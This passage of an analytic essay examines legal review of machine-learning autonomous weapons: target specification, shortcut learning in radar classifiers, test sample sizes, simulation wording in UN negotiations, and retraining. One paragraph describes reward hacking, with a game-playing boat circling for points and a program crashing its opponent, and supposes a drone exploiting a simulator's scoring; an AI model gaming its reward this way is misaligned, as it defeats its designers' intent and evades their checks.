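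Testing can solve part of the paradox. An artillery officer can allow for stray shells without knowing which will stray or why. A commander could likewise allow for a classifier's unexplained errors if testers had measured how often they occur in similar conditions. But testers have no rate for errors that appear only in untested conditions. The reviewer can forbid use in those conditions, but only if somebody can recognise them.

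On UNIDIR's account, if a review gives an army no specific reason to expect a problem, the army doesn't have to plan for it and couldn't reasonably be at fault for ignoring it. This should worry reviewers, because an army that tested less would have less to plan for. The standard from the Galić case limits this only a little, because it depends on the information available, and poor testing produces less information. Preventing this therefore depends on Article 36's requirement of a serious review, which doesn't bind every state that builds these weapons.

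### Robustness, assurance and specification

Rudner and Toner group AI safety problems into three categories. Robustness means that a system keeps operating within safe limits in unfamiliar settings. Assurance means that human operators can easily analyse and understand it. Specification means that its behaviour matches its designers' intentions. According to CSET, the third paper in the series presents interpretability as a means to assurance. The topic of the 2024 paper, uncertainty, is not one of the original categories. It fits best with robustness, because a weapon can hold fire if its model flags an object as unfamiliar.

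Assurance is close to UNIDIR's understandability, and robustness covers part of what UNIDIR means by predictability. Specification has no obvious counterpart. For example, a drone might attack burnt-out tanks as well as working ones, although its designers wanted it to ignore the burnt-out ones. If soldiers know from experience that it does this, and know why, the drone is predictable and understandable but still has a specification problem.

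CSET judges a system's specification by what its designers wanted, but a legal reviewer has to judge it by the law. If the designers meant any pickup with a tall aerial to count as military, a drone that strikes every such pickup meets its specification, yet its user may still be attacking civilians. Rudner and Toner compare specification problems to those that economists study when one person delegates a task to another whose understanding or incentives differ. A weapon that uses machine learning involves at least two such delegations, from the army to a developer and from the developer to a model. CSET's category covers the developer's delegation to the model, while the army's delegation to the developer is a matter for contracts and lawyers.

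The table sets CSET's categories, with uncertainty estimation added, against the five questions.

| Category | Questions it bears on most | What it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Aim, expected harm | Evidence that error rates measured in one place hold in another |
| Assurance, through interpretability | Aim, cancellation | An account of the features that trigger the weapon, or a sign to the operator that something is wrong |
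| Specification | Aim, doubt | A statement of what should count as a target and what to do with unclear objects |
| Uncertainty estimation | Doubt | A signal that the model doesn't recognise what it sees |

Limits are missing from the table because the "safe limits" in the definition of robustness concern how well a system performs, and a munition can perform well while searching the wrong valley. The table covers expected harm only partly, because the commander gets the number of civilians and the value of the target from intelligence, however good the model is. Cancellation also requires a radio link and enough time to use it.

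Rudner and Toner leave out how to train operators and how to integrate AI into existing networks, though they consider both worth substantial attention. For a legal review, these determine whether a finding reaches the officer who needs it. The series also has no separate paper on testing, formal verification or runtime monitoring. Of the research directions, monitoring bears most directly on limits and cancellation.

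CSET has also examined where researchers put their effort, and identified eight clusters of research with significant work on robustness, interpretability or reward learning, which concerns how a system learns what its designers want it to pursue. CSET notes that two of its researchers, Margarita Konaev and Husanjot Chahal, have discussed gaps in research on trust between people and machines that work as a team, including in military systems. Neither exercise separates research that improves a classifier from research that helps a commander judge how far to trust it.

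### UNIDIR's later work

By 2023 UNIDIR had adopted some of CSET's vocabulary. Puscas (2023), in *AI and International Security*, divides the risks of AI into those of the technology itself and those to global security. The technological risks are safety risks, cyberattacks, and poor interaction between people and machines. The safety risks are specification problems and brittleness, the tendency of a system to work well within certain bounds and fail outside them. Puscas draws on Rudner and Toner's paper on specification and interviewed Toner for the report. Another interviewee, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, said in April 2023 that 98% of researchers were working to make AI more capable, not safer. That figure seems to be an impression, not a count, and it covers the whole field of AI, most of which has nothing to do with weapons.

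Puscas mainly examines whether AI could make armed conflict more likely or worsen relations between states. In one of the report's scenarios, a surveillance drone tracks movement along a contested border. Developers trained its navigation model on the drone's own footage and simulated trips so that the drone could navigate by camera if an enemy jammed or faked its satellite signal. The vision system fails over a cluttered landscape of mountains, lakes and settlements, and the drone strays into the neighbouring country's airspace at a tense moment. The neighbour may take this for an attack and respond with force.

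If the same drone had a warhead and a target classifier, it would be a learned weapon, and its reviewer would have more to predict. Ordinary code can keep the drone inside a set area only if it has the drone's accurate position. When the drone loses its satellite signal, the learned navigation model supplies that position, so keeping the drone within its limits also depends on machine learning.

The reviewer would therefore have to find out how long a navigation error can go uncorrected. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone could travel about 1.7 kilometres off course for each minute that the error goes unnoticed. The reviewer would also need to know whether the simulated trips resembled this landscape, and what the drone does when its camera and satellite receiver give different positions. If the enemy has jammed the radio too, the drone needs some other way to end the flight. The reviewer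 could not learn any of this by testing the target classifier. A drone that strays from an empty hillside to a busy road also encounters a different mix of vehicles, so the commander's estimate of expected harm fails along with the limit.

Reviewers in different countries may disagree even when they have good technical answers. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) reports the results of two UNIDIR studies from 2025: a literature review by Netta Goussac and Magdalena Pacholska, and a study by Yasmin Afina based on regional consultations. The studies found that many disagreements about how IHL applies to autonomous weapons are old disagreements about IHL that the weapons amplify. States may not yet be ready to settle on one interpretation, but they showed significant interest in concrete measures for compliance.

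The British declaration, for example, sets a high bar for doubt, so a British reviewer might accept a weapon that holds fire less often than a stricter state would demand. Better uncertainty estimation would help reviewers in both states, but they would still apply different thresholds.

The Compendium contains scenarios for working through such differences. They cover the use of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, in wars between states and in other armed conflicts. States can use them to train legal advisers, examine technical requirements or support their own legal reviews. The user guide explains how to add a state's own doctrine and legal framework to a scenario, and how to use operational variables. Persi Paoli and colleagues deliberately provide no legal conclusions and no approach to interpreting the law.

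Varying the conditions suits the test for research well, because the test requires answers in stated conditions of use. With the armed border drone, for example, the person running an exercise could first restore the satellite signal, then move the flight to open desert, then put a town on the far side of the border. If the lawyers' answer about limits changes when the signal returns but not when the landscape changes, the reviewer knows which condition to write into the approval and which experiment to request from the testers. Someone still has to fly the drone to measure how far it drifts without a signal, because the exercise can't show that.

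## Specification: writing down what counts as a lawful target

To build a learned weapon, people label the training images, engineers choose the penalty that training lowers (or the reward it raises, if the system learns by trial and error), and someone sets the threshold for an engagement. Together these choices produce the weapon's target profile, but none of them states the legal rule. Additional Protocol I permits an attack on an object only if the object contributes effectively to military action and destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage.

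A label records only what an image shows. "Tank" is a correct label for both a working tank and a wreck, although destroying the wreck normally offers no advantage. Labels that come from past decisions also reflect any flaws in those decisions. Rudner and Toner describe a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants. Its developers trained it on the résumés of people the company had hired, and it learned to mark down résumés with words such as "women's". A model trained on footage of past strikes could similarly learn what crews used to hit, including their mistakes.

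The usual training penalty is the same whether a model mistakes an ambulance for a tank or a tank for an ambulance, although only the first error can kill people whom the law protects. Engineers can weight some errors more heavily, but then they have to choose the weights.

Setting the threshold involves a similar choice. Suppose the scores were accurate probabilities, a missed tank counted as a loss of 1, and a strike on a civilian vehicle counted as a loss of *k*. Striking an object with a tank score of *p* would then have an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*k*, and holding fire would have an expected loss of *p*, so striking would be better only if *p* were above *k*/(*k* + 1). Setting the threshold at 0.90 therefore means treating a wrong strike as nine times as bad as a missed tank, and setting it at 0.99 means treating it as 99 times as bad. IHL sets no such ratio, and using a single ratio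 counts a strike on an empty van as being as bad as a strike on a full bus.

Rudner and Toner distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the proxy the designer writes), and the revealed specification (what the system does in use). The revealed specification usually differs from the other two.

### How training rewards the wrong feature

A model can learn the wrong target profile even if every label is correct. Suppose a developer has equal numbers of tank and truck images. In these images, 96% of the tanks are on churned earth and 4% are on roads, while 96% of the trucks are on roads and 4% are on churned earth. The thermal images are blurred, so a vehicle's outline looks right for its class only 90% of the time. The ground is therefore a better clue than the outline, and a model that relies on it gets a lower penalty in training. Nothing in the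 training data shows that the ground is irrelevant to whether a vehicle is a target.

Suppose also that the model uses both clues optimally and that their errors are independent within each class. Churned earth alone makes "tank" 24 times as likely as "truck" (0.96/0.04), and a tank-like outline alone makes it nine times as likely (0.9/0.1). Multiplying these odds gives the scores.

| Outline looks like | Ground | Odds, tank to truck | Tank score |
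|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | Churned earth | 216 : 1 | 0.995 |
| Truck | Churned earth | 24 : 9 | 0.73 |
| Tank | Road | 9 : 24 | 0.27 |
| Truck | Road | 1 : 216 | 0.005 |

At a threshold of 0.90, the drone strikes only tank-like outlines on churned earth. In test images from the same source, it wrongly strikes 0.4% of trucks, because 4% of them are on churned earth and a tenth of those have tank-like outlines. In spring, when farm trucks are all driving over the churned earth of ploughed fields, the rate rises to 10%, twenty-five times the figure in the test report, even though the model is unchanged. At a threshold of 0.70, the drone would strike every vehicle in those fields, whatever its outline. At either threshold, it would not strike any tank on a road.

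In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) looked for this kind of failure in radar images. MSTAR, a public set of these images, covers ten types of military vehicle, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks. A modern neural network identified 99.1% of the test vehicles correctly. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a frame of background 16 pixels wide, and trained and tested the network again. It still identified 73.3% of the vehicles correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

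This shows that the background reveals the correct label, but not that a network given the whole image uses it. Other evidence suggests that it does. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) reports that networks trained on MSTAR rely on both the vehicle and the clutter around it. Shaya also trained a network on images of 40 civilian vehicle models in two plain landscapes, then tested it in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Accuracy fell from 96.8% in the familiar landscapes to 22.8% in the new scenes. A network given only the vehicles reached 30.8% in the new scenes, so the background had been misleading the first network. That accuracy is still poor, so the background accounts for only part of the fall.

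Ordinary accuracy figures can hide the problem. Shaya tried a second network, which its developers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It also scored 99.1% on the full MSTAR images, and with the vehicles blanked out it scored 79.2%, about six points more than the first network. Shaya recommends that developers report accuracy for the background alone and for the vehicle alone, beside the usual figure. Reviewers should ask for both, because they help show what the weapon would be aimed at. If a model scores well without the vehicle, reviewers have reason to doubt that its usual accuracy figure will hold in places that look different from the training images.

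A system that learns from a reward can exploit a faulty specification by earning the reward in a way the designer didn't want. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. In one case that Rudner and Toner collected, a boat in a racing game scored more points by circling in a harbour and repeatedly catching fire than by finishing the race. In another, a noughts-and-crosses program won by making moves that crashed its opponent's software.

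These cases have limited bearing on a drone whose only learned part is a classifier. The classifier's training involves no sequence of actions that could exploit a scoring rule, and its nearest equivalent to the boat's trick is its reliance on churned earth. A drone that learns attack manoeuvres in a simulator is much more like the boat. If the simulator awards a point for every hit on an armoured vehicle, the drone may learn to keep hitting the same wreck. Engineers would probably notice this, since crude exploits usually become obvious before deployment, according to Rudner and Toner, who worry more about subtle faults that testing doesn't expose. A slight preference for parked vehicles, which are easier to hit, could be one such fault.

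### What a sensor can describe

Objects that are military by nature suit a target profile best. In the ICRC's comparison, a weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship. But a weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

Even the first category has exceptions. Some armies build ambulances on the hulls of armoured personnel carriers, and a thermal camera may not pick up the red cross on the side. The ICRC accepts only "to some extent" that objects in this category can be classified in advance.

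Objects that are military by use pose a more basic difficulty. In a case from the ICRC, a civilian bus carries soldiers for a time, then returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes. Its shape, heat and speed may be the same throughout. More training images wouldn't help, because two identical images can need opposite labels. An intelligence report could distinguish them, but a profile made of sensed features doesn't include such reports. Objects such as a bridge that enemy troops are about to cross can also become military through their location or purpose, and their status then depends on what the enemy intends.

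The GGE's rolling text of December 2025 would have restricted autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature. The draft report of July 2026 lacked this restriction. The ICRC asked states to restore it, and also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons whose target profile represents people.

The reasons for that ban are largely about specification. IHL protects soldiers who surrender, but states have never agreed on a single way to do it. France and Belgium are among those that treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. A soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor like one about to shoulder it. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy to get help, and their status can change within seconds. A civilian who steals weapons from a base loses protection if the aim is to help the other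 side, but not if it is personal gain, and a camera can't detect the difference. Developers could train a model to recognise raised hands, which would spare some people, but the rule protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender.

Proportionality is even harder to reduce to features a sensor can detect. According to the ICRC, even the advantage of destroying identical objects changes as the wider battle develops. Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military objectives, so nobody can finish judging proportionality at launch if the target cannot be fully verified by then. The ICRC says commanders must assess every possible strike before launch, which is realistic only if there are few possibilities.

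### Attempts to encode the rules

Some researchers have tried to write the law into software instead of relying on a model to learn it from examples. The best-known early attempt is the "ethical governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues built in 2009. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) describes it as a component that suppresses, restricts or transforms a system's lethal output to keep it within the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

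Arkin's team encoded prohibitions taken mostly from the laws of war and obligations to fire taken from the rules of engagement. The governor allowed a strike only if no prohibition applied and at least one obligation did. It then searched for the weapon and release point that would do the least damage, and checked that damage against a table that allowed more harm for more important targets.

In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack. Encoding can alter the law, and it had made the governor's rule much broader. The written description prohibited attacks on cultural property, but the formula prohibited attacks on any identified target near a cultural landmark. In another simulation, the governor chose a release point that spared a hospital and an apartment building but might have killed the people in a taxi.

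The values in the damage table were hypothetical. In a real system, whoever filled in the table would decide how much harm is excessive. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concludes that no known ethical governor could make the inferences needed to assess proportionality. The governor also needed another part of the system to identify the target correctly. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that someone or something has to classify the situation before the coded rules can apply, for instance by recognising that a civilian has joined the fighting.

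In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (2023), Zurek, Kwik and van Engers worked out which legal tests and variables a hypothetical device would need. They based their framework on the targeting cycle, the series of assessments that military commanders make before assigning force.

Work from 2025 and 2026 offers better ways to write exceptions. Defeasible deontic logic is a formal language in which rules make an action obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and a higher-ranking rule can override a lower one. A programmer could write one rule that forbids attacks on a school and a higher-ranking rule that permits an attack while soldiers are firing from it. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) uses this logic to encode laws for robots, and *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs*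 (2025) uses language models to translate legal texts into it. Neither encodes IHL. The logic would settle which school rule prevails, but someone would still have to determine whether soldiers are firing from the school.

Research on the ethical governor has also moved away from weapons. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) describes a governor for robots that handle objects. The governor represents ethical considerations as levels of risk across the robot's possible decisions.

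*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses IHL to test language models in military decision-making, not to control a weapon. It turns the Protocol's targeting rules into measures of legal risk and borrows a threshold for acceptable civilian harm from US military practice. A fixed threshold is useful for comparing models, but it leaves out the military advantage, as do the error ceilings in the second section.

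An army that put such a number into its software might come to treat the number as the rule. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* similarly argues that using AI for targeting "mechanises" relatively indeterminate parts of the law. Programmers would also have to choose whose law to encode, given the long-standing disagreements over IHL that Persi Paoli and colleagues describe.

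### Whether specification comes first

Specification arguably has to come before the other research directions, because they all measure a system against some standard. Testers can't count errors until someone has decided what an error is. If labellers wrongly mark every pickup with a tall aerial as military, testers who use the same labels won't notice the mistake. An uncertainty estimate would estimate only how likely the system is to match those labels, and a formal proof would show only that the software has the property someone wrote down.

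Other work can help before developers finish the specification. A limit that keeps a munition inside one valley needs no definition of a tank. Shaya exposed a fault without a written description of a tank, using only the assumption that the vehicle ought to matter. Specification and testing also improve each other. For example, testers who find that a model confuses tractors with armoured vehicles at dusk give its developers a reason to revise the labels.

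Reviewers can also judge a weapon by their own standard instead of the developer's specification. Their lawyers could assemble hard cases, such as armoured ambulances, wrecks and requisitioned buses, label them according to the law and compare the weapon's responses with those labels. Some cases would be impossible to label from the image alone, and these would be especially useful because reviewers could forbid uses in which they are likely to arise.

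A poor specification may also be good enough if the army restricts where it uses the weapon. *Bombs, Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction is at its core a rule about how people use weapons, not about the weapons themselves. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (2026), a paper on drone defence, similarly objects to making distinction a direct requirement for machine-learning development without context. On this view, a crude target profile is acceptable wherever nothing the law protects will match it.

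The arithmetic in the second section supports this, because the expected number of wrong detections is zero when no civilian vehicles are present, however crude the profile. Navies have worked this way for decades. Sari cites the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has engaged airborne threats automatically since 1980. Rudner and Toner reached a compatible conclusion in 2021, that machine learning would suit only narrow, tightly prescribed settings until researchers found better ways to convey complex objectives.

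Restrictions can also replace some of the evaluation that nobody knows how to encode. *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality* (2023) suggests three methods: keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians, having commanders judge proportionality beforehand for particular strikes, and giving each type of military hardware a "price tag" of acceptable collateral damage. The first two leave the judgement with the commander. The price tag is closer to Arkin's table, but it gives every object of a type the same value, whatever the state of the battle.

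Restricted use works best against missiles, submarines and other targets far from civilians. On land, the commander has to know that civilians are absent and will stay away until the weapon stops searching. Even then, a tank crew may stop and signal surrender while the tank still matches the target profile. The commander also needs to know which objects other than enemy military vehicles could trigger a strike. In the ICRC's view, activating an autonomous weapon without that knowledge is itself an indiscriminate attack.

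## Testing, and what its results allow a reviewer to conclude

Testing is the main way to find out which objects trigger a learned weapon, and legal reviewers rely on it more than on any other technical evidence. Engineers call the whole activity test, evaluation, verification and validation. Testers record what the system does, and evaluators judge what the records mean for the intended use. Verification means checking the system against its written requirements, while validation means checking that a system meeting those requirements does what its users need in the field. The drone that strikes every pickup with a tall aerial, as its designers intended, would pass verification but should fail validation if local farmers' pickups have tall aerials too.

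How far the results support a judgement about future attacks depends on the number of trials and on where the testers ran them.

### From clean trials to an error rate

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical munition in the second section claims that it mistakes no more than 0.1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. Testers show it *n* civilian vehicles and it makes no mistakes. The true error rate may still be above zero, because a munition that rarely makes mistakes can pass a short test by luck.

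If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the munition has a chance of 1 − *p* of getting each vehicle right, and a chance of (1 − *p*)^*n* of getting all of them right. The reviewer wants to rule out any error rate that would make such a clean run very unlikely, which by convention means a chance below 5%. The highest rate that the reviewer can't rule out is therefore the one for which

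(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the error rate after *n* independent trials without an error, is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support the developer's claim of a 0.1% error rate, the testers need about 3,000 trials with civilian vehicles and no errors.

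The 95% means that if the munition's error rate were 0.1% or more, at least 95% of such tests would produce an error. It is not the probability that the error rate is below 0.1%.

An error doesn't refute the claim, but the testers then need more trials to support it.

| Errors in the test | Civilian vehicles needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
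| 3 | about 7,800 |

A shorter test gives the commander a much worse estimate of expected harm. After 300 vehicles without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%. In the second of the two places compared earlier, which had 5 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, that rate would produce 20 wrong detections on average and fewer than five right ones. At the upper bound from the 3,000-vehicle test, there would be two wrong detections on average.

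The longer test is hard to pass. A munition whose true error rate is exactly 0.1% would get through 3,000 vehicles without an error only 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, a munition would need a true error rate of about 0.0075%, roughly thirteen times lower. Developers therefore have a reason to try again after a failure, and reviewers should ask how many times they tried. In fourteen separate attempts, a munition with a 0.1% error rate is more likely than not to pass at least once.

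### Which vehicles, and where

The calculation is valid only if testers sample vehicles under the conditions in which the weapon will be used. If they film 3,000 vehicles on German motorways in summer, the 0.1% applies only to those conditions. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do worse in Germany or Russia because the landscapes differ. Researchers call such a difference distribution shift. More trials in Houston would not show how much worse the model does elsewhere.

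Even a well-chosen sample supports weaker claims about each kind of vehicle than about the whole mixture. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 vehicles are tractors and the munition makes no errors on any of the 3,000. The upper bound on its error rate is 0.1% for the mixture but about 10% for tractors. The difference hardly matters on a motorway, but on a road where nearly every vehicle is a tractor at harvest time, the commander should use the 10% bound. Establishing a 0.1% bound for each of ten kinds of vehicle would take 30,000 vehicles, and establishing separate bounds for day and night would double that. A reviewer who can't get that many trials can still approve the munition for places where the traffic resembles the test sample.

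Trials also have to be independent, and images from video often aren't. A test set of 3,000 images may contain only 100 vehicles, with 30 frames of each. If the munition treats every frame of a vehicle the same way, the test amounts to 100 trials, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. If results for the same vehicle are only partly correlated, a standard correction is to divide the number of images by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of frames per vehicle and *ρ* is the correlation. With 30 frames and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 images count as about 770 independent trials, and the bound is roughly 0.4%. The correlation can't be estimated from a test with no errors, so a cautious reviewer would count each vehicle as one trial.

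A simulator can supply 3,000 different vehicles in an afternoon, in any weather, and can include scenes too dangerous to stage, such as refugees walking past a burning tank. But the resulting bound applies only to vehicles as the software models them. If the software leaves out the heat a tractor's engine gives off after a day's work, a million simulated tractors won't reveal errors caused by that heat.

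To check the simulator against reality, testers can film real vehicles, recreate the scenes in the simulator and compare the munition's decisions on both. Suppose they do this for 300 vehicles and every pair of decisions matches. By the rule of three, the decisions could still differ for up to 1% of vehicles. The munition's real error rate could therefore be as high as 1%, even if it made no errors in a million simulated trials, and running more simulations wouldn't lower that bound. Simulation is much more useful for finding errors, because testers can check whether an error found in the simulator also happens in a field test.

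### The dispute over "realistic" simulations

The GGE's rolling text of December 2025 called for testing that included "realistic simulations" of use in operational environments. In its comments on the text, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots was wary of testing based on such simulations. In September 2026, states in the GGE disagreed about how closely simulations should match the conditions of use.

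The Chair then proposed deleting "realistic", because it was unclear what would count as realistic. According to the United Nations transcript of the morning's debate, he said that earlier changes had aimed to limit testing to simulations, so that no battleground would become a testing ground. Russia proposed "simulations in the operational environment", which could be read as allowing tests on a battleground. Brazil, without naming Russia, cautioned against wording that might suggest tests in real operations.

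Ireland wanted to keep "realistic" and argued that purely virtual simulations would not give reasonable certainty about how a system performs in changing scenarios. According to another United Nations transcript, Mexico and Australia also asked in the afternoon to restore the word, and Ukraine said that simulations must reproduce the actual conditions of use. The United Kingdom wanted to require simulations only "when necessary", since a state may be able to establish a weapon's performance by other means. This is reasonable if the other means are real trials in the right places.

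As a compromise, the ICRC suggested that simulations should be, as far as feasible, "representative" of the expected operational environment, and Singapore and Panama supported this. "Representative" is a better word than "realistic", because a simulator can depict every scene accurately and still include no tractors. Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, proposed applying "representative and anticipated" to all testing, with simulation as one method. It also objected that the Chair had deleted "variable" before "environments", because the change would allow testing in a narrow range of places. Utrecht's version comes closest to what the rule of three requires, because it also covers real trials, which can be unrepresentative too.

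The United States proposed that states test how reliably a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, so that people could understand its effects and use it in compliance with the rules on attacks. This would help reviewers, because a test designed to answer a legal question is more likely to record the details they need, such as which kind of civilian vehicle the weapon misidentified.

### What testers lack

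Armies need error rates for places where nobody has run a test. In *Artificial Intelligence And War*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kuntz (2025) found that the US Defense Department lacks tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be, and that it does not appear to be developing them. She sees this as a risk both to military effectiveness and to compliance with the law of war. For a weapon that uses machine learning, the closest equivalent to an artillery firing table would be a tool that takes the season, terrain and traffic of a new place and gives a defensible error rate.

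Experts from the United States, China, India and Europe spent nearly two years in unofficial talks on how to test military AI, and agreed on 22 practices. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, summarises them in *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). The experts want test data from conditions as close as possible to deployment, ideally from the real world. They want test plans to state when testers will use simulation and how they will validate it, especially where an enemy is likely to jam or deceive the system. They also want tests of the whole weapon as well as its parts.

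Testing the whole weapon is expensive. Testers can show a classifier 3,000 recorded vehicles without launching anything, but this won't reveal errors that come from the camera mount, the navigation or the link between the classifier and the steering. Sixty complete flights without an error support only the claim that the error rate is below 5%. A reviewer will therefore usually have strong evidence about the classifier but weak evidence about the whole weapon.

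Two of the 22 practices directly support legal review: designing tests that can show whether a system complies with the law, and planning how the results will reach everyone who needs them. CNAS's summary gives no sample sizes or acceptable error rates, and the practices are not binding on any government.

Testers' independence also matters, because the people who build a weapon want it to pass. In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is separate from the weapons programmes, oversees operational tests of major systems. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. This left fewer outsiders to oversee the realistic testing that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for in autonomous weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that Hegseth has since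 called for the department to adopt AI at "wartime speed".

Records of how weapons perform in use could make up for some missing tests. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, notes that US regulators require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles on public roads. The CNAS group suggests that governments consider standards for investigating serious incidents with military AI. But records of strikes would probably undercount errors. Police can examine a crashed car, while an attacker may never learn whether a vehicle it hit behind enemy lines was a tank or a civilian vehicle.

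### Updates, retraining and learning in the field

Retraining can make a test report out of date, and an army can't avoid this by forbidding updates. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja explain in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that AI systems need changes over time to maintain or improve their safety and effectiveness. Test results can also go out of date while the model stays the same, for instance when the enemy starts moving troops in a new kind of lorry.

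Repeating the whole test after each monthly update would take 36,000 fresh vehicles a year. Testers could reuse the old images instead, which would show whether the new version has lost an ability. But developers who see the results will tend to adjust later versions to those images, and the test will gradually stop measuring how the munition treats vehicles it hasn't seen.

A method that takes less work is to run the old and new versions on the same recent footage and look only at the vehicles on which the two versions disagree. The new version's error rate can't exceed the old version's rate plus the rate of disagreement, so testers don't have to label the rest of the footage. If the two versions agree on 30,000 varied vehicles, the upper bound on disagreement is 0.01%, and the old evidence applies to the new version with almost no adjustment in conditions like those in the footage. If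 they disagree on 40 vehicles, testers can check which version was right on each.

Testing each new version doesn't work for a weapon that keeps learning during operations, because there is no fixed version to test. Two drones that leave the factory identical may behave differently after a week of different flights. Some lawyers would repeat the legal review at intervals after deployment, perhaps with software that reports when a system's behaviour has changed.

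An Article 36 review is supposed to find problems before an army uses the weapon. If reviewers look only at what a drone has already learned, it may already have attacked in ways nobody reviewed. Each review would therefore have to cover the drone's present behaviour and everything it could learn before the next review. That is realistic only if engineers restrict what the drone can learn. A munition might learn to aim further ahead of a moving tank, for example, but not to change its target profile or strike closer to civilians than the reviewer assumed. Even with such restrictions, someone would need access to each drone during a war to review it.

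### Which changes require a new review

States disagree about how large a change to a weapon has to be before they must review it again. The GGE's December text covered modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant" because the word invites permissive readings.

By September the provision used the adjective "substantial". The United Arab Emirates wanted to keep it so that minor amendments wouldn't automatically lead to reviews. New Zealand objected that a state might need a review to find out whether the impact was substantial, and suggested "material" if the group wanted a qualifier. The United Kingdom also preferred "material", which it said was more familiar to legal reviewers. Russia wanted to delete the whole provision because it thought legal review already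 covered such cases.

Cyber weapons, which also change often, have a similar test. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, distinguishes "significant changes", which require a new review, from "minor changes" that don't alter operational effects. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano propose using this standard for AI systems but acknowledge that the boundary is hard to define in practice.

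The United States proposed the most useful wording, although it would have been content to drop the provision. It proposed reviewing changes that could make a weapon unlawful in all circumstances or substantially change the circumstances in which its use is lawful. A reviewer can apply this test to measured error rates. Suppose an update raises the hypothetical munition's error rate on civilian vehicles from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the state allows at most 5% of detections to be wrong, this change, which an engineer might call minor, halves the number of civilian vehicles permitted per tank from 50 to 25, so the conditions in the reviewer's approval are out of date.

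New Zealand's objection applies to this wording too, since somebody has to measure the change before anyone can classify it. Comparing the two versions on the same footage would largely meet the objection. Testers could make this comparison after every update without a lawyer, and the state could decide in advance at what rate of disagreement, or after what kind of error, the weapon goes back to the reviewer.

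### Access to the manufacturer's data

Reviewers may not be able to see the evidence even when it exists. Goussac and Liivoja point out that the companies that design a weapon may hold extensive performance data that a legal review could use, but that contracts and proprietary claims can restrict access to it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of military AI, argues that company secrecy about development and military secrecy about use together make the problem worse.

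According to Vestner and Borgesano, a state buying weapon software from another state must conduct its own legal review even if the seller has already done one, and it should do so while considering the offer.

Goussac co-wrote a SIPRI report on military procurement. According to a summary on the website of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), states are changing their procurement processes to adopt military AI faster, and should use the opportunity to put their legal obligations into practice. Armies specify how people will interact with a system and carry out legal reviews during procurement. The buyer also has the most bargaining power at this stage, because it has not yet awarded the contract.

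Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US Congress to make certification a condition of such contracts. Each system would come with a model card, a standard document that lists the assessments performed, representative training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses. Reviewers could start from this list, but someone other than the manufacturer would still have to check it.

The most valuable addition a buyer could ask for in the contract would be a record of every trial, with the vehicle, place, time, sensor and result, so that the reviewer could count the tractors and spot the repeated frames. The buyer could also require the company to disclose failed tests of earlier versions and let the army run its own tests on vehicles the company has never seen.

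Companies might resist handing over their records, and some states would support them. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on the last day of the GGE's session that nothing in the report should be read as requiring anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. An army could still run its own test without any of these, because the test needs only a working munition and 3,000 civilian vehicles.

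## Robustness to changed conditions and to deception

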